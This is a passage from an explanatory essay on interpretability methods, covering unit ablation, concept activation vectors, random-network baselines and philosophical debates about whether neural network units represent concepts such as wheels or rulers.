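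*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a case in which either of two units, A and B, is enough to turn the output on. When there is a wheel, both units are on. As with the stripes and manes in the zebra example, switching off one of them doesn't change the answer. "The network uses A", "the network uses B" and "the network uses both" all predict the output perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the first two are equally simple. But if a researcher switches A on when there is no wheel, the output also comes on, which "the network uses B" fails to predict. Doing the same with B rules out "the network uses A", leaving only "the network uses both". In a real network, according to the paper, nobody knows in advance which changes will separate the explanations.

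Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to state beforehand what result would prove them wrong. They consider the claim that feature-selective units are the foundation of how networks function too vague for any experiment to refute. Predicting that such units exist is testable but weak, since they could exist without doing anything. A better hypothesis predicts that removing them lowers accuracy. The strongest version predicts that removing units for curves lowers accuracy on round objects, in proportion to each unit's selectivity. Similarly, removing the wheel unit should lower accuracy on cars, buses and bicycles but not on boats.

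Requiring losses to be proportional to selectivity may be too strict. Two equally selective units can have very different weights to the next layer, and the network may have a backup for only one of them. Disproportionate losses would refute the hypothesis as stated, but they would not show that the network makes no use of the units.

### The right effect for the wrong reason

A unit can respond to wheels and affect the score for "car" without the two being connected. For example, a unit might have an activation of 3 for wheels, plus 2 if the picture contains shiny metal, and a weight of 1 to the "car" score. Switching it off for a photograph of a shiny car lowers the score by 5, but only 3 of that is due to the wheels.

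In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) gives the example of the language model BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". BERT correctly rates "waves" above "wave". A researcher who thinks that BERT's activations record which nouns are singular removes that information, and BERT then rates the two verbs about equally. The result fits the hypothesis, but the same change may have scrambled the information about how the words fit together, including which noun goes with the verb, and that could have had the same effect.

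Harding sets three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about it, the system must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to get the property wrong. She measures information by how much the activations $h$ reduce uncertainty about the property $Z$:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about a property $Z$ before anyone looks at the activations $h$, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of all pictures show a wheel, the uncertainty about whether a picture shows one is one bit, and activations that always reveal the answer carry one bit of information. To test whether the system uses this information, a researcher changes the activations so that they carry less information about the property but just as much about everything else. If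 the output gets worse, the system was using the information.

Leaving everything else unchanged is hard, as Harding admits. A reasonable compromise is to check the few other properties that could produce the same result, such as sentence structure for BERT or shiny metal for the wheel unit. The experiment with the erased wheels already partly controls for shiny metal, because the bodywork is equally shiny in both versions of the photograph. If the wheels were dull, restoring the unit brings back only the 3 that came from the wheels.

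Mistakes are useful evidence because the unit's activation doesn't match whether a wheel is present. Suppose the unit responds to a round hay bale and the network answers "car". If lowering the unit's activation to its usual value for pictures without wheels corrects the answer, then the output depends on that activation even when there is no wheel. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies similar conditions to a small network that compares faces. When part of that network wrongly marks two inputs as the same, the error helps explain why the network gives the wrong label.

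*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to the condition about mistakes, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. That may be a good reason to leave the condition out of a definition, but mistakes are still useful in experiments because they help to show which of two things the output depends on.

Some philosophers think a state must do more than carry information and influence later processing to count as a representation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) illustrates the difference between information and representation with tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age even though nothing in the tree has to use it. For a state to be a representation, the paper requires that later operations respond to what the state is about, not merely to its position in a pattern. The doctor probably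 doesn't need to settle whether a unit meets this requirement. If adding a ruler changes the diagnosis through a certain unit, the model relies on the ruler whether or not the unit is "about" rulers in this deeper sense.

### Outside the test images

Test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so a shortcut that works on the training images will also work on the test images. Duede cites a study which found that image networks trained on popular benchmarks overwhelmingly used meaningless statistical patterns that held across the whole benchmark. Measuring a unit on 10,000 more photographs from the same source would not reveal that a network was using such patterns.

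Research on lying provides an example of a better test. Williams and colleagues describe how Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to detect from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that such classifiers often picked up features that were only correlated with truth in the training examples, and that they did not work reliably on other examples. Marks and Tegmark built new sets of statements to address this problem. They also shifted the activations along the directions they had found, which made the models treat false statements as true and true statements as false. Supporting the original claim required both the new data and the intervention.

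No finite test covers every input, as with any generalisation, but a researcher can limit the claim to a stated range, such as daylight photographs of road vehicles. The claim should also state the task. In Harding's account, activations represent a property relative to a task, so a unit that represents wheels when a network sorts cars from boats may not do so when the same network sorts cars from lorries. *Representation in large language models* describes this as a drawback because it makes each finding less general. For an inspector it is more of a safeguard, because a finding about one task should not reassure anyone about another.

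Findings about a unit may also no longer hold after the network is retrained. Duede points out that one more training example, or a second training run, can change what every unit contributes, and he takes this as a reason to doubt that units have definite content at all. That goes too far, because a wheel unit in one trained network can have a stable role there even if the next version has no wheel unit. But someone who checked the old version has to check the new one as well.

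### Testing a direction instead

If the wheel unit accounts for only an eighth of the effect, a combination of units may account for more. Kim and colleagues introduced a way to test such a combination in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The researcher collects pictures with and without the concept, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations of one layer. A simple classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to this boundary is the concept activation vector, $v$.

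To find out whether the concept influences a class, the researcher moves a picture's activations $h$ a small distance $\varepsilon$ along the vector and measures the change in the class score $z$:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{z(h + \varepsilon v) - z(h)}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose a layer has two units, the car score is $h_1 + h_2$, and the wheel vector is (0.6, 0.8). The car score's sensitivity to "wheel" is then 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so more "wheel" raises the car score. In the special case where the first unit alone represents "wheel", the vector is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is 1.

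Researchers have used the method to find that colours such as red influence how networks classify fire engines, and that one network associated aprons with women. Freiesleben counts these findings as evidence that networks learn some human concepts. Users can test almost any concept they can illustrate, including one that nobody considered during training, so the method does not have the fixed list that limits network dissection. But Räz notes that it can detect only information that a flat boundary can separate.

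A claim about a direction depends on the same five premises as a claim about a unit. Freiesleben warns that if basketballs are the only orange things in the example pictures, a vector for "basketball" may really be a vector for "orange". Adding orange pumpkins to the pictures without basketballs would fix that case, but not the coincidences nobody has thought of. Sensitivity also shows only how the model's output would change if the activations moved along the vector, not whether wheels in real photographs move them that way.

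The experiment with the erased wheels can also test a direction. Instead of restoring one unit, the researcher restores only the part of the layer's activations that lies along the wheel vector. If the score rose from 0.50 to 0.80, the direction would account for three quarters of the effect, six times as much as the unit. The comparison somewhat favours the direction, because it came from training a classifier that could use any of infinitely many directions, while the unit was one of a few hundred. Testing vectors trained on the same pictures with shuffled labels would show how much of the advantage comes from this wider choice.

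### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found areas of its brain where activity correlated with the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many areas without correcting for the number of tests, to show that others were making the same mistake with living subjects.

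*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on networks has the same problem. Many of its methods, not just sparse autoencoders, produce convincing explanations even for networks with random weights. Leavitt and Morcos describe an early case with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an answer. Many of these maps stayed nearly the same when researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones, and some looked much like the output of a program that only traces edges.

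The remedy is to run the same analysis on random networks and see how often they do as well. If $B$ is the number of random networks and $k$ is how many of them match or beat the trained one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 random networks does as well as the trained one, $p$ is 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.048, just below the usual limit of 0.05. The fair comparison for a wheel unit is with the best wheel unit in each random network, because the researcher also picked the best one in the trained network. Le and colleagues similarly compared their face unit with the best unit before training.

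The paper tried this with classifiers that read information from whole layers. One test used BERT's activations to predict whether each of 1,000 film reviews was positive. Every layer did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from 100 random versions of the model. In a test on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. A third test predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. A model's embeddings of the names accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location before they entered the first layer, and about 38 per cent after they had passed through random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the final layer.

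These results show that a network's activations can contain information just because it was in the input, but not that a trained network makes no use of it. A random network's activations will reveal whether a picture is mostly red because the pixels do, and a trained network may still use red to recognise fire engines. Comparing trained and random networks tests what training added, so it can't establish whether a concept affects decisions. Testing whether the network uses a concept requires changing the picture or the activations.

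### When no unit turns up

Failing to find a ruler unit also would not show that the mole classifier ignores rulers, since a pattern over many units might represent them. Rulers might also be missing from the list of concepts the researchers tried, as with Räz's shiny tube.

Duede observes that inactive units may matter as much to a classification as active ones, since learning that something is absent is informative. For example, a unit might have an activation of 2 for every picture without wheels and 0 for every picture with them, and a weight of −1 to "car". The images that activate it most would show trees, cats and faces, with no obvious common theme, so nobody would call it a wheel unit. Switching it off for a photograph of a car would change nothing, because its activation is already 0, but it would lower the score for "car" by 2 whenever wheels are missing. A researcher would discover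 this only by switching it off for pictures without wheels, such as one of a sledge.

To show that a model does not use a feature, researchers have to change the feature and check that the answers stay the same. For the mole classifier, they could add rulers to some photographs and erase them from others, across different kinds of mole and skin. If neither the diagnoses nor the scores behind them changed, that would be good evidence that rulers don't affect how the model classifies such photographs, regardless of what its individual units respond to.

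### Does Freiesleben's verdict still hold?

Räz reads the evidence about concepts more favourably than Freiesleben does, and he requires less of a network to say it has a concept. He thinks having a concept means having certain abilities, including the ability to connect it with other concepts. One network that was trained only to name scenes developed a unit for airplanes, because airplanes help to identify both airfields and hangars. Räz sees such cases as evidence that networks learn relations between concepts and not just lists of examples.

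Räz is cautious about the evidence for concepts in individual units, although Freiesleben describes him as finding it compelling. Räz calls the methods unreliable and says that individual neurons are not the only place where networks represent concepts. He suggests combining methods with different weaknesses and trusting the concepts on which they agree. This helps against errors specific to one method, such as a search for an ideal image that gets stuck, but it would not help with the orange basketballs if every method used the same photographs.

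Duede thinks much of the dispute comes from using "representation" in two senses. In the functional sense, a representation is an internal state that affects behaviour, and Duede considers it trivial that networks have those. In the relational sense, a representation corresponds to something in the world, as a scale model corresponds to a bridge. Duede finds no good reason to believe that single units represent parts of the world in this way. His example is a network that predicts how much energy a chemical compound releases or absorbs as it forms. Its makers reported that the first layer groups elements as the periodic table does, and concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that they assumed the layers had chemical content without showing that they did.

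This warning is useful to scientists who hope to learn chemistry from a network, but it matters less to the doctor, who is asking whether rulers affect the model's diagnosis. Even if the doctor could prove that they do, she would learn something only about the model and nothing about skin cancer. Freiesleben's criteria use both senses, since coactivation ties a unit to things in the world and functional role ties it to the output.

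Freiesleben ends by saying he would accept that a network represents human concepts in single units if someone showed him a network whose units met both of his criteria. The 2026 studies of language models have weakened the first half of his case, because many units now have descriptions that predict their strong activations well. The repair test by Tigges and colleagues linked units' effects on predictions to the units' descriptions, so it is also relevant to why a unit matters.

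The second half of his case has held up better. Single units sometimes control one decision, as the Sudoku units did, but those units passed on an answer that earlier layers had computed. More often, a model needs several units for one concept but still works if any one of them is removed. Freiesleben's definition allows for this because it lets a combination of units be the "part" that represents a concept. By his criteria, the group of Texas units that Arora and colleagues suppressed is a better candidate for representing Texas than any single unit in it.
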